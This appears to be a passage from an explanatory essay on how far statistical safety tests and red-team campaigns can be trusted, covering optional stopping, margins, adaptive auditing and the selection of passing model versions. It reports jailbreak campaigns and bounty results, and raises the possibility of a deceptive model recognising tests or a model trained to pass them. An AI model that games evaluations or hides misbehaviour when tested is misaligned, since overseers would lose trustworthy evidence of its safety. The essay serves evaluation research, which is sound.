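In the second row, the new version failed three times as often as the old one, yet the result counts as strong evidence that nothing changed. In the last row, an ordinary significance test would give a p-value of about 0.002, but the Bayes factor for a difference is below 3. The uniform priors cause this. Two rates drawn independently from 0 to 100% differ by 33 percentage points on average, so a difference of two points is much closer to zero than to a typical difference under these priors.

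Suppose the old version really fails 1% of the time and the new one 3%, and a developer tests both on one prompt after another. In 46% of attempts, neither version will fail on the first 19 prompts, and the developer can stop there with a Bayes factor above 10 for no difference. If there is a failure, the developer can continue. The Bayes factor then passes 10 at 38 prompts per version if each has failed once, or at 39 if there has been only one failure in total. By the 39th prompt, 70% of such comparisons will have produced a Bayes factor above 10 for no difference. If the developer instead ran exactly 39 prompts per version and checked only at the end, 63% would. In this case, most of the misleading results come from the prior, and optional stopping adds to them.

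### The case for Bayesian monitoring

Two groups of researchers have reported good results for Bayes factors with optional stopping. One group, Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues, took a frequentist approach in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing With Bayes Factors* (2017), counting how often the Bayesian t-test gives the wrong answer when the true effect is fixed. As de Heide and Grünwald summarise the procedure, the experimenter collects at least 20 observations and then stops as soon as the odds reach a threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 7, the procedure wrongly accepts "no effect" less than 4% of the time if the true effect is at least 0.3. It also needs considerably fewer observations on average than an ordinary t-test designed for the same error rates.

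This is good evidence that optional stopping can work well when the experimenter has chosen the threshold for a particular smallest effect. But the effect used here, 0.3, is large for safety testing. If a model has a failure rate of 1%, an effect of 0.3 means a rise to about 7% if the standard deviation is that of single results, or to about 11% if it is that of paired differences. The 4% figure does not cover smaller regressions. In the earlier example with a normal prior, when the harm is 0.1, a single look after 200 prompts has a 41% chance of giving a Bayes factor of 7 or more for no difference. De Heide and Grünwald also warn against extending the results to two-by-two tables.

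The other case comes from A/B testing, where a website shows different users two versions of a page and compares their behavior. Deng, Lu and Chen, then at Microsoft, proved the calibration result that Rouder had simulated in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016). In one of their simulations, half the runs had no effect and half had an effect of 0.2, and the experimenter declared a difference at a Bayes factor of 9. Compared with a fixed sample of 100 observations, stopping early raised the chance of a false positive from 1.8% to 6%. It also raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 47% to 60% and cut the average run to about 55 observations. Of the differences declared, 9% were false, which is within the 10% that odds of 9 to 1 imply.

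Deng and colleagues argue that the false discovery rate is the right one to control for a company that makes many small decisions and wants most of them to be correct. They recommend controlling the false-positive rate when a single mistake would be very serious, as in clinical trials. A developer deciding whether to release one model is in much the same position as someone running a clinical trial, except that the serious mistake is to miss a difference.

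Their best answer to the problem of default priors is to learn the prior from past experiments. The method estimates the proportion of experiments with a real effect and how widely the real effects spread around zero. It starts with guesses for both and uses them to calculate the probability that each past experiment had a real effect. The average of these probabilities becomes the new estimate of the proportion. The method then re-estimates the spread from the observed effects, weighting them by the same probabilities and subtracting the part of the spread due to sampling error. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

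A prior learned this way could largely fix the problem in the earlier example. Suppose past updates show that real harms have a standard deviation of about 0.1, instead of the 1 in the standard normal prior. The Bayes factor for no difference then cannot reach 3 before 800 prompts or 10 before 9,900. After 1,000 prompts, an update with a harm of 0.1 has a 0.3% chance of producing a Bayes factor of 3 or more for no difference, compared with 16% under the standard normal prior. However, the test must be much longer, which is harder for a developer who pays for each agent run than for a website with millions of visitors.

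The method assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones. A website may have thousands of earlier experiments on the same measure, but a developer has far fewer earlier releases, and a new training method could cause a new kind of regression. The method also needs a minimum spread, because it cannot distinguish arbitrarily small effects from no effect. Deng and colleagues recommend a minimum of roughly twice the typical standard error. If past comparisons used 200 prompts each, the spread could not go below 0.14, even if most real regressions were smaller.

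Prior odds can make a finding of no difference even easier to reach. Deng and colleagues report that for most website measures the prior odds of a real effect are below 1 to 5. A developer who used odds of 1 to 5 would start at 5 to 1 in favor of no difference, and a Bayes factor of 3 in the same direction would raise this to 15 to 1. Low odds of an effect make sense for small changes to a web page, because most of them do nothing. To justify similar odds for retraining a model, a developer would need separate evidence that retraining rarely affects safety.

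Deng and colleagues do not recommend continuous monitoring for every test. If a change affects users only at weekends, an experimenter who starts on a Monday may accept "no effect" before the weekend. A safety test has the same problem if it runs the easy categories of prompt first and the regression affects a later one. Deng and colleagues also rule out going back through the full data to pick the most favourable stopping point, so a developer who finds a harm after 2,000 prompts cannot report the Bayes factor from the first 100.

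### Testing against a margin

"No difference" is also an awkward claim for a safety test. Almost any change to a model will alter its failure rate a little, and a developer needs to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse. The standard design for this in medicine is the non-inferiority trial. Researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate, and test whether the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least that much. An equivalence trial also limits how much better the new treatment can be, but a developer rarely needs that limit because a safer model is welcome.

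*Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) develops Bayes factors for these trials, and *baymedr* (Linde and van Ravenzwaaij, 2023) provides software for calculating them. A regression test with a margin of 0.1 compares the hypothesis that the harm is below 0.1 with the hypothesis that it is above 0.1. With the standard normal prior split at the margin and a required Bayes factor of 10, the results after 200 prompts are as follows.

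| Claim tested | Chance of a pass, no harm | Chance of a pass, harm of 0.1, one look | Chance of a pass, harm of 0.1, four looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Harm below 0.1 | 50% | 8% | 17% |

The margin cuts the false passes by more than half and has little downside when the new version is harmless. It works because the test is now whether the harm is above or below 0.1, so an average of 0.1 is no longer evidence for the claim.

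A Bayes factor that compares everything on one side of a boundary with everything on the other does not solve the problem of optional stopping. Pawel and Held show that the standardised result needed for such a Bayes factor to reach 10 stays nearly constant as data accumulate. Repeated significance tests at a fixed level have the same property. With the boundary at a harm of 0.1, a model with exactly that harm is therefore certain to pass eventually if the developer can keep testing without limit.

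A null hypothesis of exactly 0.1 harm restores the 1/k bound, just as the boundary null does for a failure rate. The simplest test compares this null with a harm of zero. If the developer requires a Bayes factor of 10, any model whose harm is 0.1 or more has at most a 10% chance of ever passing.

Pawel and Held study this kind of comparison in a real drug trial, with no effect tested against one particular effect. When they required a Bayes factor of 10, the chance of misleading evidence stayed below 5% for every sample size and number of looks they plotted. That figure assumes that the true effect is one of the two values tested. In the regression test, harms between zero and the margin matter less because the developer has already decided to tolerate them, but a model whose harm is more than half the margin will often fail to pass.

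This protection again requires more data. After 200 prompts, only 18% of harmless updates would have a Bayes factor of 10, and a harmless update needs about 470 prompts on average to reach it. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. A margin of 0.1 would allow a failure rate of 1% to rise to almost 3%, so a developer might prefer 0.05. That allows a rise to about 1.8% and takes nearly 1,900 prompts. The developer has to fix the margin before testing begins, because someone who has already seen the average harm can always find a margin that the model will pass.

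## What does a red-team campaign show when it stops?

If a red team finds a jailbreak, the model can be jailbroken, regardless of why the team stopped. A campaign that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The earlier calculations for a run of clean tests assume that every test has the same chance of exposing a failure, but red-teamers choose each attack in light of previous ones to try to improve their chances.

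Testers may end a campaign at the first success, at a deadline, or when they run out of ideas. A deadline set in advance carries no information about the model. Running out of ideas can be informative stopping, because the log doesn't record why the testers thought nothing else was worth trying. A reader can't tell whether they stopped because the model was strong or because the team was weak.

### One model, many success rates

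Evaluators usually summarise a campaign by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Suppose attacks from family A work 0.1% of the time on a certain model, and attacks from family B work 4% of the time. Three teams each plan exactly 360 attempts, so none of them uses optional stopping. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

| Attempts from family A | Attempts from family B | Expected success rate | Chance of no success |
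|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 270 | 90 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 180 | 180 | 2.1% | 0.05% |

A run of 360 clean tests gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a failure rate below 1% over the boundary null. The first team gets this result in almost half of its campaigns and the third team almost never does, although both test the same model. The first team's mixture of attacks does succeed less than 1% of the time. But an attacker has no reason to use that mixture, and one who uses only family B will succeed 4% of the time.

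If a team learns as it goes, its success rate changes even within one campaign. Suppose the testers alternate between the families until something works, and then stay with the family that worked. Their expected success rate is 3.1% over 100 attempts and 3.8% over 1,000. The Bayes factor formula assumes a single failure rate θ for the whole run, which this campaign doesn't have. Stopping-rule independence doesn't solve this, because it only concerns when testing ends.

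Recording the family of each attack solves part of the problem. Each family then has its own rate, and the testers' choices between families cancel out of the Bayes factor, as stopping decisions do, provided those choices depend only on recorded results. If the first team has no successes, its Bayes factor is 9.3 for family A but only 1.05 for family B, which correctly reflects how little the team learned about B. Recording families still provides no evidence about a family of attacks that nobody on the team thought of.

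Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate measures something definite only once the evaluator has specified the threat by stating what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks serve, and what resources the attacker has. The evaluator also has to say how the results of several attempts at one goal are combined, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

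One published comparison credited a jailbreaking method with 89% success and a rival with 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each goal, while the rival's final prompt had one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

### The same effect in a real campaign

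*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand.

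| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices multiplied the attack success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini, even though the expert did not tune the attacks to a particular target. Grok's rates of 6.3% and 77% each reflect both the model and one way of choosing attacks, so neither is its "true" attack success rate.

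### Two hypotheses that allow adaptive choice

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) replace the single success rate with two hypotheses that still make sense when the tester chooses cases adaptively. They divide the possible inputs into subgroups, such as chemistry questions or medical notes about housing. A subgroup is a failure mode if it makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and the model's average score on it is below a threshold q.

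The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so every subgroup of at least that size scores q or better. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases, meaning that from case m at the latest, the auditor will select only subgroups that score below q. Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

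| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False |
| A failure mode exists and the auditor settles on it in time | False | True |
| A failure mode exists and the auditor does not settle on it in time | False | False |

The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without raising the overall chance of a false rejection above 5%. They can both be false, as in the last row, where the model correctly passes the audit even though it has a failure mode.

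### How the auditor bets

The test of the model's null works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, using anything learned so far, then draws a case from it at random and scores the model's answer. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the subgroup's true score is 55%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.45/0.15, or 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65.

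As in the test against the boundary null, the expected multiplier is 1 if the true score is at the threshold and below 1 if it is above it. Under the model's null, every subgroup the auditor may choose scores at least 85%, so the auditor cannot make the bets favourable by choosing particular subgroups. The stake is therefore an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. Under the null, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

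The auditor can therefore change the kind of test after every result without losing this protection. In this example, three wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the null hypothesis for the model. If the auditor has found a subgroup with a true score of 55%, rejection takes about 12 to 15 cases on average.

Zhou and colleagues improve the bets in two ways. The auditor can use earlier results to set the size of each bet instead of always betting on 55%. The auditor can also split the stake into portions and start betting them at different times, so that early losses, while the auditor is learning where the model is weak, don't use up the whole stake.

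### Why passing takes longer than failing

To test the auditor's null, the auditor waits until case m and then bets that the chosen subgroups score above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor has to wait. Suppose the budget is 40 cases and a test often passes models at case 30. The first 30 results could be the same whether or not the auditor would find a failure mode at case 35, so the test would also pass models too often when the auditor's null is true.

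With a threshold of 85%, each right answer can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.85, so a pass needs at least 19 right answers after the waiting period. With a budget of 40, that makes nearly 60 cases in all.

Formally, a pass shows only that after case m the auditor was not always choosing subgroups below the threshold. An auditor who always picked the easiest questions would pass many models with serious failure modes.

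A pass means more when the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, which Zhou and colleagues define as eventually settling on subgroups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. A theorem shows that with such a strategy, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. An auditor who settles on a failing subgroup has shown that one exists, and by definition a consistent auditor eventually settles on a failing subgroup if there is one.

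Some automated strategies meet this condition, including random sampling combined with a suitable statistical model of where the AI system fails. But the theorem doesn't give a sufficient budget, and an auditor cannot confirm consistency from a campaign that found nothing. For a human red team with a deadline, the condition is an assumption about the team's skill.

### What the experiments found

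In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's correct and incorrect answers to 448 difficult science questions. Accuracy on chemistry questions ranged from 25–40% in the worst of the three versions with a failure mode to 60–77% in the mildest, and was 92–96% in the version without one. The threshold was 85%, a subgroup had to make up at least 5% of the questions, and the budget was 40 cases out of a maximum of 250. They ran each method 100 times per version.

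The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It found failure modes much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance, and it did best when it used both improvements to the betting. No method reported a failure mode when there was none. Zero errors in 100 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is within the guaranteed limit of 5%.

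An auditor who knew where the failure mode was could reject the null hypothesis for the model after 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues say their procedures can sometimes reach rigorous conclusions from as few as 20 observations. With a budget of 40, the only conclusion possible that early is that the model fails. The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had failure modes, and Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence that the model is robust.

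The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. Over 40 runs of up to 400 cases each, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories, and the same betting method again did best. Only an auditor told in advance which categories were weak needed fewer cases. Changing the budget to 10 or 70 in the first experiment did little to change how the methods compared.

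### What a team may claim after finding nothing

FAR.AI drew its random attacks from a defined population, so the results can be used to estimate how common universal jailbreaks are in that population. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 0.3%. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even 0.3% could mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks support no such limit because they were not a random sample, and they show only that the attacks this red-teamer chose did not work.

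Zhou and colleagues' method might not detect jailbreaks this rare. Suppose 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks, and an auditor somehow gathers all of them into a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population. That subgroup would still be 94% harmless, well above a threshold of 85%. The null hypothesis for the model would be true, even though an attacker would still have hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks to find. To detect them, a safety team would need a much smaller ε or a much higher threshold, and therefore many more tests.

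Timm and colleagues also express the result as a cost. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 to find it. But the calculation only puts a lower bound on the average cost for attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. If 0.3% of attacks worked, the average search would take about 333 attempts, but one attacker in ten would succeed within 35. The same $14,200 applies to Grok 4.5 in biology, where the team also found nothing, so the figure partly reflects how long the team searched.

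Grading errors weaken the claim further. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human labels, it missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Gemini and an earlier Grok were similar. For the Claude and GPT models in that check, the 200 labelled responses contained no true successes, so the grader's miss rate for those models is unknown.

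The largest gap is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, using 1,500 attacks, yet The Decoder reports that experts at AISI developed one for cyberattack requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the two teams may not have tested the same system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone has also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which describes its own result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) as "not a certificate of safety".

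More testing effort supports a stronger claim, but effort is hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by filters, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody managed all ten in an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic did not count one apparent success, because a software error had let text through after the filter flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable if the claim is only about the filters, but a claim about the whole system that the testers attacked should include it.

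If discoveries came at a constant rate per hour, 4,720 hours without one would mean an average of at least 1,600 hours per discovery, with 95% confidence. But an hour of a beginner's work is not equivalent to an hour from an expert who has learned how the filters respond. Even for one team and one model, the time needed to find a jailbreak can vary greatly with the target. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* says jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

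OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers match the attack to the adversary named in the claim. A claim about expert misuse needs the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, and weaker testing supports only a claim about simpler attacks. Testers should also report the safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and the time spent.

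A defensible claim from FAR.AI's campaign is that in July 2026, 1,500 attacks chosen without adapting to the target produced no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that the grader recognised. The campaign does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol has no universal jailbreaks, and estimating the probability that none exists requires a prior for the attacks nobody tried.

Outsiders may also be unable to learn what other testers have found. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants need the company's consent to publish their findings. The lack of published jailbreaks in these areas is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has found one.

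## What if failed runs are dropped or the model is changed between tests?

The Bayesian argument for ignoring the stopping rule covers neither practice, because it assumes that the developer reports every result and that one failure rate applies throughout. In both cases an unsafe model can pass with a Bayes factor that contains no arithmetical mistake. (Calculations without a named source are original.)

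### Restarting until a run passes

In the test against the boundary null, requiring a Bayes factor of 10 limits the chance of a false pass to at most 10% in a single run. A developer who abandons a disappointing run and starts again with fresh prompts adds another chance of a false pass, again up to 10%. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

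The actual risk depends on how soon the developer gives up on a run. In the right-hand column of the table, the model fails exactly 1% of the time, and the developer abandons each run at its first failure and passes the model after 360 clean tests in a row.

| Runs the developer is willing to start | Highest chance of a false pass that the 10% limit allows | Chance of a false pass if each run ends at its first failure |
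|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 24% |
| 20 | 88% | 42% |
| 50 | 99% | 74% |

With no limit on restarts, this model is certain to pass eventually. It takes about 37 runs on average, but most end early, so the total is only about 3,600 prompts. A model that fails 2% of the time would need about 72,000 prompts, which would be too expensive at $200 a task but affordable with short automated prompts.

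### What the missing runs do to the evidence

A reader who knows about the restarts should calculate the Bayes factor from the probability of the report under the whole procedure. Suppose the developer was willing to start ten runs and would report any that passed. The chance of getting such a report is 24% for a model at exactly 1%, and 74% when averaged over the flat prior from 0 to 1%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 3.1, instead of the 10 calculated from the passing run alone. If the developer would have kept restarting until a run passed, a pass was certain under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the report is not evidence for either.

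More detail helps the reader. If the developer says that the passing run was the third, the Bayes factor is 3.3. If the developer also reports that the earlier runs failed at prompts 120 and 70, the reader has the full record of two failures in 550 tests, and the Bayes factor is 2.7.

Combining the evidence from every run restores the 10% limit. The developer can treat all the results as one long run, which gives the 2.7, or multiply the Bayes factors of the separate runs (0.78, 0.64 and 10.05), which gives about 5. Multiplying works because no test can raise the expected Bayes factor of a model that fails at least 1% of the time, even after a restart. The answers differ because multiplying starts each run from the flat prior again, without using what the earlier runs showed about the failure rate. Either method is valid if the developer chooses it beforehand. The model in this example does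 not pass under either.

### A new version has a new failure rate

Pooling works for restarts because the model stays the same. If a developer gets 200 clean tests, retrains the model, and gets 160 more, pooling them gives 360 clean tests and a Bayes factor of 10. But only 160 of those tests are of the retrained model, and on their own they give a Bayes factor of 2.5.

The pooled figure does support a weaker claim, that at least one of the two versions fails less than 1% of the time. Yang and Chen find the same limit in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), where a company privately tests several variants and submits the best. Their test can show that one of the company's variants really beats a competitor, but not that the submitted one does.

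Restarting the count for each version avoids using evidence from old versions, but it gives the developer more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer passes any version that completes 100 tests without a failure, which is a Bayes factor of 174 under the uniform prior split at 1%. A version that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing. If 20 versions all have that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.867²⁰, or 94%. The record would look like progress, with several failed attempts followed by a success, even though none of the developer's changes made the model safer.

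Requiring 360 clean tests from each version cuts the chance of a false pass from 94% to 1.4%. But if all 20 versions fail exactly 1% of the time, the chance is still 42%.

These figures assume that the versions' results are independent, but versions of one model often fail on the same prompts. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 similar variants can inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how correlated their scores are. If 20 versions were equivalent to only five independent tries, the 94% would fall to 51%.

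### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian who selects the best of several candidates does not need to correct for the selection. The posterior for each candidate is already based on all the data, and identifying the best one adds no data. This seems to conflict with the 94% figure.

Suppose a developer believes that each new version has a 20% chance of failing on 0.2% of prompts and an 80% chance of failing on 2%, independently of the other versions. If a version passes 100 tests without a failure, the probability that it is the safer kind rises from 20% to 61%, whether it was the only version tested or the only one of 20 to pass. If the developer's belief is accurate, 61% of the versions that pass will be the safer kind. The 94% chance that at least one of 20 versions passes assumes that all 20 fail on 2% of prompts, which has a probability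 of only about 1% under this prior.

Now suppose the versions share their faults, so that there is a 20% chance that all of them fail on 0.2% of prompts and an 80% chance that all of them fail on 2%. For a single version, this prior gives the same answers as before. But if two versions fail the test and a third passes, the probability that the third is the safer kind is 6%, compared with 61% when the versions are independent, because the earlier versions' failures are now evidence against it.

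According to Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), the paradox arises because a prior that treats candidates as independent draws from a known distribution implies that the investigator already knows how good candidates are in general. The other candidates' results therefore don't change the estimate for the best one. In Senn's example, the best of a set of similar drugs has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. With independent priors, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many others there were. If the drugs all share one true effect and there are 100 of them, the estimate falls to about 1.

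Restarts are different, because they test the same model every time. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn contrasts the best of ten treatments with the best of ten samples from a single treatment. A Bayesian with independent priors doesn't need to adjust the best treatment's result for selection, but does need to adjust when someone has split one treatment's data into ten samples and reported only the highest average.

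*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose students' true ability follows a standard normal distribution, a test measures it with an error of the same size, and colleges admit anyone who scores above zero. If an admitted student scored 1, the best estimate of their ability is 0.5. Now suppose instead that students who score below zero retake the test until they score above it, and their school reports only the final score. A reported score of 1 then implies an ability of only 0.10.

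Testing a retrained model is partly a test of a new model and partly a retest of the old one. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, note that it may be unclear which description fits, and recommend correcting for selection to be safe.

Default priors make the problem worse. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, measured each with error, and selected the 932 most striking results. When the prior was the distribution that had generated the quantities, 95% credible intervals contained the truth for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, the intervals contained the truth for only 65.4% of those selected, but for 95.1% of all 100,000. A developer who checked the flat prior on unselected results would have found nothing wrong with it. Dawid later commented that when investigators choose what to study after seeing the data, the answer's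 sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

Picking a winner from several versions can lead an analyst to overrate or underrate it. In *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) calculate the size of this bias when the analyst uses only the winner's result. The analyst overrates the winner if the versions are more alike than their measurement errors, and underrates it if the errors are more alike. An analyst would therefore overrate the winner among similar versions tested on separate sets of prompts. Testing every version on the same prompts makes the errors more alike and so reduces this overrating.

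### Evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards give some idea of how much selection inflates results, although most measure ability or popularity rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Some companies could test variants privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

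Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. This gap is unremarkable because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that could publish the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving its model. Their simulated estimates of the gain from testing more variants are less reliable, because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

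Selection can inflate a winning score even if every entrant submits one model and hides nothing. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly ranking models on a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, which ranked 173 models on 500 programming tasks, their correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Keeping the tasks secret does not remove this bias, because the bias comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

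In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to what a developer does between tests. They searched for instructions that would improve the exam scores of 11 models, then compared ways of reporting the result. When they reported the best candidate's score on the questions used to choose it, the score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure. That gap overstates the effect of luck, because the reference is close to an average over all the shortlisted candidates, and the best candidate may really be better than the average one. Picking the winner on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gives a cleaner comparison. The scores from reused questions were 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the scores from this split method.

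A difference of a point or two matters little when a model scores 40%. But when failures are rare, the same process can make a 2% failure rate look like zero. If 20 versions each fail 2% of the time and each is tested 100 times, the best one will probably show no failures.

### Luck and training towards the test

Passing a test by luck does not make a version safer. If it fails 2% of the time, it has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 fresh tests, so repeating the test will usually reveal the problem. Training towards the test is a different problem because it changes how the model behaves. Yang and Chen's guarantee therefore excludes variants that a developer creates in response to benchmark results.

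If the developer has trained the model on the test prompts themselves, new prompts of the same kind may reveal this. They will not help if the model has learned to behave well on that whole kind of prompt. Suppose a version now fails on 0.1% of prompts like those in the test but on 3% of the prompts people send after release. More tests of the same kind will give increasingly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, which is true for that kind of prompt, but no statistic calculated from those tests can reveal the 3% failure rate after release.

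Singh and colleagues produced this kind of effect on purpose. They raised the share of a model's training data that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that developers can still learn a lot from a test if they use it only to reject models. It compares this to asking passers-by to translate a phrase into French, where the first to succeed probably speaks the language. Training a model to pass the test is more like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds to anyone who can say a particular phrase in French, because people who speak no French will look it up.

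How well rejecting models works depends on how accurate the test is and how many of the models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test. A model that passes then has only a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already rewards many things correlated with alignment. It advises keeping some measures out of training, because the developer's ability to measure alignment afterwards depends on them.

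Fixing a fault lies somewhere between rejecting a model and training it to pass. If a developer finds that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice, retraining it on varied chemistry questions may solve the problem. Retraining it on rewordings of the failed prompts could produce the same score but may improve only its answers to the test.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic seemed to run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and use the results to guide further training. This implied that the stopping rule was to continue until the model passed enough evaluations and then release it.

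Under such a rule, every released model has passed, so nostalgebraist asked what a pass could show. A model might pass because it learned to behave well only in the tested situations, because it was deceptive and recognised the tests, or because that version was lucky.

Two co-authors replied that this did not describe their assessment well. One accepted the description for routine behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but said that Anthropic had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests. The assessment was adaptive, with testers inventing new ways to provoke bad behaviour. The co-author conceded that the same problem could still arise, since a developer could keep retraining until its best testers no longer found anything, but said that Anthropic had not tried hard to do this for this release.

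The other co-author said the rule was to keep testing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem justified delaying the launch. If the team had used one evaluation heavily in training, it gave more weight to others. But it did not strictly separate the evaluations used in training from those used to assess the model, and it had not set any aside until the end. This co-author found the earlier snapshots somewhat reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development.

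Both also said that the assessment was not a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. According to the first co-author, the case for release rested on the judgement that Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This answers the charge that Anthropic released the model on the basis of a compromised test, but later models may be too capable for the same argument to apply.

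The replies show that the process was more varied than nostalgebraist had supposed, and a model is less likely to have learned to get around tests that keep changing. But testing "until we are reasonably confident" still means stopping at a favourable verdict. Nobody can calculate the chance of a false pass, because that chance depends on the team's judgement and on how each result influenced training.

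### Tests that training never sees

Nostalgebraist suggested that some evaluations should give feedback much less often, ideally only once, after development ends. This is very effective against selecting a version that passed by luck. If the developer picks one of 20 versions and then gives it 100 fresh tests, a version that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 100, however many other versions there were. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses this design to study models that rewrite their own instructions. It compares each model's score on the questions used to choose between rewrites with its score on 600 others.

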